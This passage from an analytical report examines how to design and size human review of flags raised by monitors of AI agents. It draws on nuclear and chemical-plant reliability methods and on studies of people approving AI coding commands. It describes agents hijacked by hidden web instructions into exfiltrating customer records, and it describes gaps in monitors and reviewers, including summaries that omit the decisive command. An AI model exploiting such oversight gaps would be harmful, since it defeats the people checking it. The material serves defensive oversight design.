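The owner is responsible for the whole review step and needs the power to change it, for example by hiring another reviewer. For the most serious risks, Srivastava also wants someone other than the system's evaluators and business owners to authorise the system's use. Otherwise, the people under pressure to launch would also be judging whether the safeguard is good enough.

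The log needs a separate timestamp for each step. If it shows only when a flag arrived and when someone closed it, a reader can't distinguish a long queue from a slow decision. The time a reviewer spends on each case is also worth recording, since Srivastava treats very quick reviews combined with a near-total approval rate as a sign of rubber-stamping.

The company must set the pass mark before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. The pass mark should cover both misses and false alarms. It also determines how large the test has to be. Srivastava accepts a claimed error rate only if the upper end of its uncertainty range is within the limit. Reviewers who miss 10% of dangerous cases have less than a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so 29 dangerous cases without a miss support a limit of 10%. A limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 such cases without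 a miss.

### Working out the time budget

The deadline has to be based on the time to harm, not on what the staff find comfortable. Suppose an agent in the invented company starts collecting customer records and will send them out 60 minutes later unless it is stopped. The table compares three ways of stopping it, with invented times in minutes.

| Step | Lead stops the run | Reviewer pauses it after judging | Reviewer pauses it before judging |
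|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises the flag | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Flag waits in the queue | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewer reads the case | 6 | 6 | – |
| Reviewer reaches the lead | 10 | – | – |
| Lead decides | 10 | – | – |
| Stop or pause takes effect | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 56 | 36 | 30 |
| Left of the 60 minutes | 4 | 24 | 30 |

With the lead in the chain, the company has four minutes to spare. If the lead misses the first call and rings back five minutes later, the data are gone. Letting the reviewer pause the run shortens the chain by 20 minutes without making anyone work faster. The lead still decides whether to end the run, but the agent stays paused during the call.

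Pausing the agent before judging the flag saves only six more minutes and interrupts work on every flag. That isn't worthwhile when the process already leaves 24 minutes to spare, but it is for an agent that could do harm in 35 minutes. If an agent could do harm within 15 minutes, the harm would occur before the monitor raised the flag, so changing the human steps would not help.

The 60 minutes is an estimate, and the company should base it on the fastest credible version of each dangerous action. If it used the average time to harm, reviewers would be too late in about half the cases. Miché and Périnet grade a human barrier only if it meets minimum criteria for response time, independence and efficiency.

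#### The nuclear regulator's comparison

NUREG-1852 gives a more careful way to do this sum. Some US nuclear plants rely on operators who leave the control room during a fire and set equipment by hand to keep the reactor safely shut down. The guidance helps the regulator's staff judge whether such actions are good enough. The comparison has four parts:

1. The plant estimates the time available, which runs from the cue for the action to the harm if nobody acts.
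2. It estimates the time required. This is the sum of diagnosis time, in which operators work out what is wrong and decide to act, and implementation time, in which they fetch tools, walk to the equipment, act and check the result. A timed demonstration has to support the estimate.
3. It compares the two times.
4. It shows that there is extra time for whatever the demonstration left out.

The third part can show only that the action is feasible, meaning people can do it in time. An action is reliable if different crews can do it repeatedly, in somewhat different conditions, with a high success rate. In the guidance's example, a crew that succeeds in one of three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

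For the invented company, the cue is the flag, which comes 15 minutes after the dangerous action and leaves 45 minutes to respond. The route through the lead takes 41 minutes, so it is feasible if the estimates are right. When the reviewer pauses the run after judging, the human part takes 21 minutes.

In 2004 a panel of experts considered, for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, how much extra time is enough. Its results suggested a factor of two, meaning that a plant would show it had twice the time the demonstration took. The proposed rule behind this work never came into force, and the commission says explicitly that plants need not always show a factor of two. It published the exercise mainly to illustrate how analysts can think about delays. The factor can still serve as a rough check on the company's two designs. The lead's route would need 82 minutes but has only 45, while the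 reviewer's pause would need 42 and just fits.

The extra time covers ordinary problems. The guidance mentions locked doors, stiff valve wheels, faulty radios, and differences in people's memory and reactions under pressure. At the company, a demonstration on a quiet afternoon would not show that a login could expire, or that a new reviewer could need ten minutes for a case that a veteran reads in six.

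Under the guidance, a plant whose demonstration fails can change the action, for example by keeping tools where people will need them or by splitting the work among more staff. If that isn't enough, the plant should protect the equipment by other means, such as fire barriers and automatic suppression. For the company, the equivalent of a fire barrier would be removing the agent's access to customer records.

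The comparison is limited because engineers can model how a fire spreads, but the company has no similar model of how fast an agent might act. The regulator also warns that a simple yes-or-no comparison may not work when the task is complicated and only tens of minutes are available. The company's 45 minutes fall in that range, so it would also need to know how often its people finish late.

### Checking the reviewers' capacity

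The ten minutes in the queue are realistic only if the reviewers keep up. At 6 minutes each, 120 flags take 720 minutes, or 12 of the company's 24 staffed hours. Flags arrive in bunches, so the other 12 hours give the reviewer the slack needed to catch up.

Queueing theory shows how much. If flags arrive at random and each takes exactly 6 minutes, the average wait in minutes is

6 × load / (2 × (1 − load)),

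where the load is the share of staffed time that the reviews fill. At a load of 0.5, the average flag waits 3 minutes. At 216 flags a day the load is 0.9, and the average wait rises to 27 minutes, even though the reviewer still has more than two free hours a day. The lead would then stop the dangerous run after 73 minutes, 13 minutes too late.

Now suppose that many agents read the same web page with hidden instructions, and the number of flags rises fivefold to 600 a day. Reviewing them takes 60 hours, and the company has 24 hours of reviewer time a day. The backlog grows by 36 hours of work, or 360 unread flags, every day. The company would need three reviewers working at a time to keep pace.

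Waits exceed the time budget long before the end of that day. In the lead's version, a flag can wait at most 14 minutes, the planned 10 plus the 4 to spare. During the surge, each hour brings 150 minutes of work, and one reviewer can do 60. If the queue starts empty and flags arrive evenly, the wait passes 14 minutes a little over 9 minutes into the surge. If the reviewer can pause runs, a flag can wait 34 minutes, and the wait passes that limit about 23 minutes into the surge.

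This also shows a fault in one of the degradation controls suggested earlier, which brings in a second reviewer when the queue passes 15 flags. Fifteen flags take 90 minutes to review, so the second reviewer would arrive too late for most of them. The company should call the second reviewer when two or three flags are waiting.

Extra staff may take an hour to arrive, so the specification also has to cover the time until then. The company's rule does this with a default pause, which stops any run whose flag has waited ten minutes. During a long surge, hundreds of paused runs would pile up and managers would want to switch the default pause off, so the specification should name who may do that.

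Staff could also shorten the queue less visibly by raising the monitor's score threshold. Reviewers would then meet every deadline, but only because many cases no longer reached them. Under Srivastava's method, staff must escalate overload, on the grounds that a signal isn't being monitored if nobody reads it. The method also includes a list, for senior managers, of the checks that the company lacks the resources to run, so that nobody can quietly mark them as less important.

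The reviewer has the full 24 hours only if they have no other duties during that time. NUREG-1852 doesn't let a plant count fire brigade members among the people available for manual actions, because they would be needed in both places during a fire. A reviewer who also answers customers' calls during an outage has the same problem.

### When people follow the rule and the rule is wrong

A review step can have a trigger, a trained reviewer, a deadline and a complete record, and still fail because its decision rule uses the wrong criterion. OpenAI's handling of one ChatGPT account in 2025 appears to be an example.

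In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account. OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes the company's threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

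On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims died at the town's secondary school (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

By OpenAI's account, staff followed the rule. The monitor raised a flag, and people read it and compared it with the threshold. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company considered referring the case to police. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the procedure could have passed this case.

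In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary said that OpenAI had changed its criteria "several months ago" with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. She said the new criteria take into account that some users pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would now refer the same account to the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for failing to alert the police.

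The wording of the threshold hardly changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still says that the company notifies police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But the evidence that reviewers may accept as a sign of such a risk did change, and this was enough to reverse the decision on the same account. "Imminent and credible" was therefore incomplete as a decision rule. To make such a rule testable, a company also has to write down what counts as evidence, preferably with worked examples of cases that meet the threshold and cases that don't.

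It is unclear when the criteria changed. Global News asked for the date but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If "several months ago" means before the attack, OpenAI already had the wider rule while the old decision on the account still stood. A specification should therefore define which closed cases reviewers must reopen when the decision rule changes. Reviewing every closed case might be impossible, but OpenAI could start with accounts it had banned for violence and considered referring.

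The ban didn't fully work either. After police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed. The reviewers could close an account, but that did not keep her off ChatGPT. If the specification gives reviewers "authority to block", it should also state what the block has to achieve, and someone should check that it does.

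Outsiders can't check whether the reviewers applied the old rule correctly, because OpenAI has not published the conversations. McIntyre reports that in November 2026 the company asked a judge to dismiss lawsuits over the shooting and to keep the chat records sealed. No one knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later. The case is good evidence that the old criteria were too narrow for this user, but it doesn't establish how wide the criteria should be.

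### The case against a lower threshold

A lower threshold brings more innocent people to the attention of the police. OpenAI gave this as its reason for caution, telling CityNews that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns.

In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, two academics who don't share OpenAI's interest in the matter make the same case. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, says people would hesitate to let Google monitor their email and report on them, and he sees little difference with chatbots. He worries about a rush to require disclosure, since most of what people write now passes through some company's computers. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, says AI companies already hold very sensitive information and have wide discretion over it, and that a duty to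 share it with police would make the existing surveillance problem worse.

The false reports would be numerous because attackers are so rare. Suppose that reviewers look at 10,000 accounts a month for violent content and that 5 of the owners are planning an attack. These numbers are invented:

| | Narrow rule | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planners reported, out of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless people reported | 20 | 500 |
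| Harmless people per planner reported | 10 | 125 |

The wide rule reports two more planners to the police, along with 480 more harmless people. Whether that is worth it depends on what the police do next. A quiet check of existing records has little effect on a harmless person, while armed officers at the door can traumatise someone who was writing a crime novel. Hundreds of weak reports could also make the few that matter hard to find, as the surge did with the company's flags.

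The opposing view is that a private company shouldn't make this decision alone. BetaKit quotes Solomon as saying "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". The letter didn't satisfy him either, and he says in BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments.

A company can avoid some of this conflict by adding a step between closing a case and calling the police. OpenAI describes one in which reviewers pass a limited number of serious cases to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. This should reduce false reports without raising the threshold, but the investigation has to fit within the time the company allows for responding to a threat that may be imminent.

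Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether the new rule is better. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for its count of referrals. The count is far smaller than the 126,597 child-safety reports that OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists for the first half of 2026, but the two are hard to compare. A child-safety report usually concerns abuse material or conduct that someone has already found, whereas a referral for violence is a prediction about what a person will do.

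To judge the referral rule, outsiders would need to know how many accounts reviewers examined, how many referrals the police considered unfounded, and how many people committed violence after reviewers closed their cases. A higher count of referrals alone would not show that the rule had improved, because the count would also rise if reviewers merely reported more people. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

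## Estimating how reliable a human step is before testing it

A company often has to choose its safeguards before it has tested its reviewers. Chemical and nuclear plants face the same problem with their operators, and their engineers have developed ways to estimate how often a person will fail to carry out a needed safety step.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a quick check of whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs and multiplies this frequency by the probability of failure on demand of each independent protection layer, meaning each safeguard that meets LOPA's conditions.

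Suppose that 12 times a year an agent in the invented company reads a web page with hidden instructions and tries to send out customer records. A filter on outgoing connections misses 1 upload in 100, and human review fails 1 time in 10. The company should then expect

12 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.012

thefts a year, or one in about 83 years. If human review never works, it should expect one in about eight years.

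The 0.1 in this sum is the customary figure for a person responding to an alarm. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that the 2001 and 2015 CCPS books on LOPA both allow a human response to count as a protection layer but limit its credit to 0.1. A European standard quoted by Miché and Périnet gives the same figure for an operator's response to an alarm, but 0.5 to 1 for a person acting under stress. For comparison, AIChE lists screening values of 0.1 for a plant's basic control system and 0.01 for a relief valve.

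For a human response to receive this credit, Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* requires it, like every other layer, to pass much the same tests of independence, effectiveness and auditability as a barrier on a bowtie diagram. The plant must also maintain the layer and validate its claimed failure rate. Bridges and colleagues add that an operator whose mistake started the problem can't count as the person who fixes it, because the fatigue or faulty instructions behind the first mistake may still be present. They usually want the response finished within half the time available, which is close to the factor of two suggested by the nuclear regulator's panel.

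The credit covers the whole chain, including the alarm. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether plants do enough to ensure that such a layer "really has a 90% chance of success". The instrument has to work, the alarm has to be switched on, and the operator has to know what to do and do it correctly. The company's flag review can't have a failure probability as low as 0.1, because its monitor misses 25% of dangerous actions and the chain fails at least that often, however good the reviewers are.

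If the company had a better monitor, it would next have to ask whether the reviewer's part deserves the credit. Bridges and colleagues accept 0.1 on expert judgement alone only if all four of these statements are false:

- The operator has less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- The operator has to respond without explicit criteria and instructions.
- The response involves several people.
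- The response gives no feedback on whether it worked.

If any statement is true, the plant has to calculate a failure rate or collect its own data. In the 60-minute theft described earlier, the reviewer has 45 minutes after the flag, can pause the run alone and can see that it has stopped, so the result depends on the second statement. "Any use of a password that nobody gave the agent" is an explicit criterion, but "the agent went beyond its task" leaves much to the reviewer's judgement. If the lead has to stop the run, the third statement is also true.

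Bridges and colleagues allow someone with a troubleshooting guide five minutes to make a decision about a clear alarm in a simple process and ten minutes in a complex one. They exclude diagnosis of a novel fault, which "cannot be used for IPL in LOPA". A reviewer who has to work out the purpose of an unfamiliar series of commands would therefore earn no credit.

Companies vary in how much credit they give human layers, despite the customary figure. Some organisations believe that a procedure and a training programme are enough to claim 0.1, but Bridges and colleagues reject that view. Process Improvement Institute reports that some companies give human layers no credit at all. Safety teams at Dow found it hard to judge how much credit an operator deserved, so Stack and Delanoy presented a common assessment tool in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*.

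### Scoring a human step with Omega 20

Miché and Périnet's INERIS method, Omega 20, is for risk analysts who aren't specialists in human factors. A working group that includes the operators visits the site and compares the task as written with how people actually do it. The group divides the task into detection, diagnosis and action, and grades the task only if it meets minimum criteria for independence, efficiency and response time.

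A task that passes starts at confidence level 2, and the group subtracts points for poor working conditions.

| Confidence level | Probability of failure on demand | Credited risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 times |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 times |
| 0 | 0.1 or more | None |

Each of the three parts has two requirements. Detection needs a clear signal and a person who is free to notice it. Diagnosis needs good information and adequate guidance. Action needs tolerable stress and a simple task. For each part, the group subtracts nothing if the conditions fully meet both requirements, one point if they only partly meet one or both, and two points if they fail to meet at least one. A single failed requirement in any part therefore removes all the credit.

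The table applies this to two kinds of flag in the invented company.

| Part | Flag for a stray password | Flag for an unfamiliar series of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | −1, because the flag sits in a queue with harmless ones | −1, for the same reason |
| Diagnosis | 0, because the rule names this event | −2, because the evidence is ambiguous and no rule fits |
| Action | 0, because the reviewer presses one button with time to spare | 0 |
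| Confidence level | 1 | 0 |

The reviewer gets some credit for the stray password, but a barrier that combines people and technology gets the lowest level of any of its components. A monitor that misses 25% of dangerous actions is at level 0, so the company's whole chain is at level 0 for both kinds of flag. A step that involves several people also gets level 0 unless the group confirms that everyone knows their role and that messages between them are unambiguous.

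Miché and Périnet chose broad classes because they distrust precise figures for human error. They describe an exercise by the European Commission's research centre in which 15 teams from 11 countries estimated the probability of human failure in the same nuclear incident. The methods were hard to apply, and the results were sensitive to expert judgement. Omega 20 therefore starts from a human failure probability of 0.01, which analysts may raise but never lower. It leaves out factors such as safety culture and relationships with colleagues, which can matter more than the conditions it scores.

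### Adjusting a base error rate

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a more detailed way to make such estimates. The analyst takes a base error rate and multiplies it by factors for the conditions in which people work. Bridges and colleagues adapt their factors from SPAR-H, a simplified method published by the US nuclear regulator. These are some of them:

| Condition | Multiply the error rate by |
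|---|---|
| Barely enough time, about two-thirds of the normal amount | 10 |
| More than twice the normal time, and over 20 minutes | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| High stress, such as time pressure | 2 |
| Extreme stress, such as an immediate threat | 5 |
| Poor training, or too little experience for the task | 10 |
| A boring task that needs full attention for over 45 minutes | 5 |
| A 12-hour working day | 5 |

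Their base rate is 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible. They adjust it for practice with the factor

(250/n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n/1000)²,

where n is the number of times a year that an operator handles a particular alarm, in drills or for real. An operator who handles it once a year has a factor of about 27, which raises the error rate to 0.022. The second term makes the factor rise again when an operator handles the same alarm thousands of times a year.

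Suppose the company has five reviewers who work 12-hour shifts, most of them boring. The two conditions multiply the error rate by 25. The result then depends on what the company counts as "the same alarm":

| What counts as the same alarm | Times a year for each reviewer | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag that marks a dangerous action | 72 | 4% |
| Only flags for this exact kind of danger | 1 | 55% |
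| Any flag at all | 8,760 | 62% |

The first answer would give the reviewers a LOPA credit of 0.1, and the other two would give them none. The formula doesn't specify which row to use, so the company can't use it to determine whether its reviewers are reliable. This problem rarely arises in a chemical plant, because a high-pressure alarm on a given tank is the same alarm each time.

The calculation also saves little work. Bridges and colleagues say it takes a trained specialist about 15 minutes per human response, roughly as long as a drill, and conclude that the drill is probably the better choice.

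### Two reviewers who miss the same thing

The methods so far score one human step at a time. If the company adds a second reviewer, it needs to know how often both will miss the same dangerous command. Multiplying their miss rates gives too low an estimate if they tend to miss the same commands, as in the earlier example of two approvers. This can happen because both reviewers rely on the same information, or because the second relaxes knowing the first has already looked.

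The usual correction for dependence between tasks comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), whose handbook was written for nuclear plants in 1983. The analyst judges how closely two tasks are related, for example in place and time, and picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second person fails if the first has failed. In the formulas, N is the second person's failure rate when the two tasks are independent.

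| Dependence | Second person's failure rate after the first fails | With N = 0.1 | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)N, where a is the weight given to complete dependence. At high dependence, a is one half, so the second reviewer reduces misses from 10% to 5.5%. If the two reviewers were independent, misses would fall to 1%.

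*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook gave no documented reason for the weights and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of the weights from students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, they found dependence of about 20% to 100%. The lowest estimate is above THERP's moderate level of 14%. However, each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures. In the pair with the lowest estimate, the first action failed in 5 of 15 trials, and both actions failed in 1. One more joint failure would have doubled the estimate to 40%. Because all eight pairs include at least one joint failure, they can't show how common low dependence is.

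Their analysis suggests that dependence is lower when the two actions use different parts of the operator's display. This would support giving the second reviewer a different view of the case, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. In a newer 2021 model, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has analysts work out how failure of the first action changes the next person's situation. The company could apply this by asking what the second reviewer sees after the first has wrongly approved a command. For example, a green tick on the screen makes a second mistake more likely.

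A company that can't defend any particular level can use the Fréchet bounds, which hold whatever the dependence and which gave the range in the two-approver example. If two controls fail with probabilities p and q, the chance that both fail lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

Two reviewers can't both fail more often than the more reliable one fails overall. The rate at which both fail can be as low as zero, unless their individual failure rates add up to more than 100%, in which case some failures must overlap. For two reviewers who each miss 10% of dangerous commands, the range is 0% to 10%. It would be 0% if one missed only database commands and the other missed only network commands.

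The company should plan with 10%, which assumes that the second reviewer adds nothing until someone shows otherwise. Srivastava would treat the two controls as possibly linked until a test that degrades both shows that they are independent. The company could run such a test by giving two tired reviewers the same misleading explanation from an agent.

Omega 20's rule is less severe than the upper bound. A second check before a risky activity can raise the confidence level by one, up to a maximum of 3. Adding the levels of two level-2 checks would give level 4 and credit the pair with reducing the risk by a factor of 10,000. Miché and Périnet don't allow this because colleagues who trust each other may make informal arrangements, such as one of them skipping the check.

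### A reviewer who sees only an AI-written summary

Suppose the company tries to save time by having a language model summarise each flagged run, so reviewers no longer open the log. The monitor flags one run because the agent read an unusual number of files. The summary describes those reads but leaves out that the agent also used a stray password. A reviewer recognises a routine backup and closes the flag.

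A careful reviewer would have made the same decision, and so would a second one. Assume that the summary leaves out the decisive command in 10% of dangerous cases, and that nobody can then recognise the danger. Assume also that a reviewer who gets a good summary misses 10%. One reviewer then misses

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

of the dangerous flags. An analyst who treated two such reviewers as independent would expect them both to miss 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6%. Even if their own mistakes are unrelated, the true figure is

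0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.109.

This is three times as high and corresponds to a THERP weight of 0.47, close to high dependence. Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because the joint miss rate can't fall below 10%, the share of cases in which the summary is defective.

Both industrial methods would catch this mistake. Bridges and colleagues don't accept two layers as independent if one failure can disable both. Under Omega 20, if two barriers share a technical element and do the same job, only the one with the lower level counts.

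The second reviewer could read the original log instead. If that reviewer also misses 19% of the flagged dangerous actions, independently of the first reviewer, together they miss 3.6%. But neither sees the 25% of dangerous actions that the monitor never flags. The table includes those unflagged actions and assumes that either reviewer can pause the run.

| Arrangement | Share of dangerous actions missed |
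|---|---|
| Both reviewers read the summary | 33% |
| The second reviewer reads the log | 28% |
| Both read the summary, but the monitor misses only 10% | 20% |

With these numbers, a better monitor would help more than a more independent reviewer. The figures could still be too optimistic, because they depend on summaries being equally good for every kind of danger. If the same model monitors the agents and writes the summaries, it may write its worst summaries about the same dangers it tends to miss.

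### What carries over to open-ended AI behaviour

The evidence for the customary 0.1 comes from plant operators responding to alarms, which is different work from reviewing flags. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies' plants, in which every operator responded correctly and in time. Average response times ranged from about 2 to 7 minutes, with 10 to 30 minutes available. However, a supervisor or engineer started each drill by handing the operator a card about the alarm, so the drills did not test whether operators would notice it. Every card also required a response, while nearly all of the flag reviewer's cases require none.

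Plant operators' work isn't always simple either. Process Improvement Institute (2011) notes that most tasks in chemical plants have one action per step, but an operator is nearly always doing something else when an alarm sounds, and nobody can predict the state of the rest of the process. Engineers can still usually decide in advance what a high-pressure alarm means and which valve to close, but nobody can write such instructions for every unexpected thing an AI agent might do.

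An agent's behaviour can also change. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that past failure rates are a poor guide to AI systems because these systems can find new ways to fail and developers keep modifying them. Such changes can also make estimates of reviewer reliability outdated. If next month's model writes more convincing explanations for its commands, reviewers may miss more unsafe commands, even with the same training and workload.

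The conditions for giving a human step credit carry over to AI review better than the numbers do. A reviewer still needs enough time, explicit criteria, regular practice and information the agent can't distort. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* lists nuisance alarms and alarm floods among the problems that affect operators, and a reviewer with 120 flags a day has the same problems. Fatigue and time pressure probably make reviewers less reliable, but there is no good reason to assume that a 12-hour day multiplies their errors by exactly five.

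Defenders of these estimates can reply that a conservative default is better than leaving the failure rate of human review out of a launch plan, which in effect assumes that reviewers never miss anything. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to write down their assumptions and estimate within broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when precise figures aren't available. A rough default also saves time. *Management of Human Error in a Safety Case using Bowtie* (Ilizástigui Pérez, 2018) identified 23 safety-critical human tasks in a single accident scenario at a chlorine plant, and studying each in detail would take a long time.

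The reply is convincing when a company using the default finds that it needs more protection. If human review were the only safeguard against the 12 attempted thefts a year, 1.2 would succeed each year at a failure rate of 0.1. The company would need another control, and it would need one even more if its reviewers failed more often than that.

The case for a failure rate of 0.1 is much weaker when a company uses it to show that it already has enough protection. That rate isn't conservative for open-ended judgement. The reviewers in the invented example missed 20% of dangerous flags, and real ones could do better or worse. Experiments on how people check AI outputs would be a better starting point than a figure from chemical plants. Until the company has tested its own reviewers, it should use 0.1 only for flags that have a named trigger and a written response, and only if the monitor reliably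 raises them. For all other flags, the cautious failure rate is 1. The reviewers should still read those flags, but the company should choose its other controls as if nobody read them.

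## How well people catch errors made by AI systems

The customary assumption is a failure rate of 0.1, or nine correct responses out of ten. People did far worse in a test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each had to approve or reject one clearly dangerous command, and 910 approved it.

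One company's test of one task can't replace 0.1 as a default for every human step. It also matters what the person is supposed to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover. A person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and has to know enough about the situation to do so safely.
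- Error detection. A person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy. A person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, until person and system together do better than either would alone.

The invented company's reviewers check flagged runs to detect errors. If they stopped every flagged run, they would catch everything the monitor flagged, but software could do that without them. They add something only if they can tell dangerous runs from harmless ones.

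### Why approval rates prove little

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 97%.

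Neither figure shows that users were careless. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 5 of the commands are dangerous. A user who judges every command perfectly would still approve 99.5% of them, close to the 100% approved by a user who never reads them. Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't prove that fatigue is growing either, since a better model would propose fewer commands worth rejecting.

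The rate also leaves out much of what the agents do, because users are often not asked to approve it. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had run Claude Code with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Users respond differently when Claude presents a plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than routine commands. That is plausible, but people can also reject a sensible plan because they would rather do the job another way, and a routine command gives them less to disagree with. Testing whether people notice danger requires showing them cases with a known right answer.

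### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command didn't run anything dangerous.

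Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier allows or blocks each action in the user's place. The table combines the results. Anthropic reports most of the numbers, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

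The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a backup to the classifier. They rejected 15% of the commands that it blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, misses would have fallen from 116 to 110.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome because it was testing its own product. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The result is good evidence that people busy with a coding task overlook dangerous prompts, but weaker evidence about someone whose whole job is to read flagged cases.

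Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The result is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

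### Ability to judge and willingness to object

A person who approves a dangerous command may have failed to recognise the danger, or may have had doubts and approved it anyway. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which is stronger on average for dangerous cases. The strengths of these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for harmless cases and one for dangerous cases. The reviewer objects whenever the impression is stronger than some cutoff.

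Two formulas describe such a reviewer:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. d′ measures how well a reviewer can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, and it is zero for a reviewer who guesses. c measures how reluctant the reviewer is to object. When c is zero, the reviewer misses dangerous cases at the same rate as they wrongly stop harmless ones. A higher c means more misses and fewer false alarms.

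The table compares the invented company's reviewers with two other invented teams, each judging a month's 3,600 flags.

| Team | Dangerous flags caught, out of 30 | Harmless flags escalated, out of 3,570 | Ability (d′) | Reluctance (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reviewers | 24 | 180 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Reluctant team | 17 | 36 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Less able team | 17 | 600 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The reluctant team and the less able team both miss 13 dangerous flags, but they need different help. The reluctant reviewers can judge flags as well as the current reviewers. Perhaps they now escalate only when they feel certain because the incident lead has complained about needless calls. Permission to pause a run without justifying it might help them a lot, since they would gain little from training in recognising bad commands.

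Urging the less able team to be more cautious would work badly, because at their present ability they would have to escalate nearly 1,400 harmless flags to catch 24 dangerous ones. They need better information or more training first. Their d′ may also be low because they aren't reading the flags. It measures what people do on the job, so even an expert who doesn't look at the screen scores close to zero.

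Anthropic's result can't be placed in this table because the company doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected. If they rejected 3%, the rate at which users turn down prompts in ordinary use, their d′ was about 0.8 and they were poor at recognising danger. If they rejected 0.1%, their d′ was about 2.0 and their main problem was extreme reluctance to reject commands.

### Rare dangers, long sessions and time pressure

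Rarity can lower the catch rate even when people's ability stays the same. The cutoff that does the least total damage is

c = ln(n / r) / d′,

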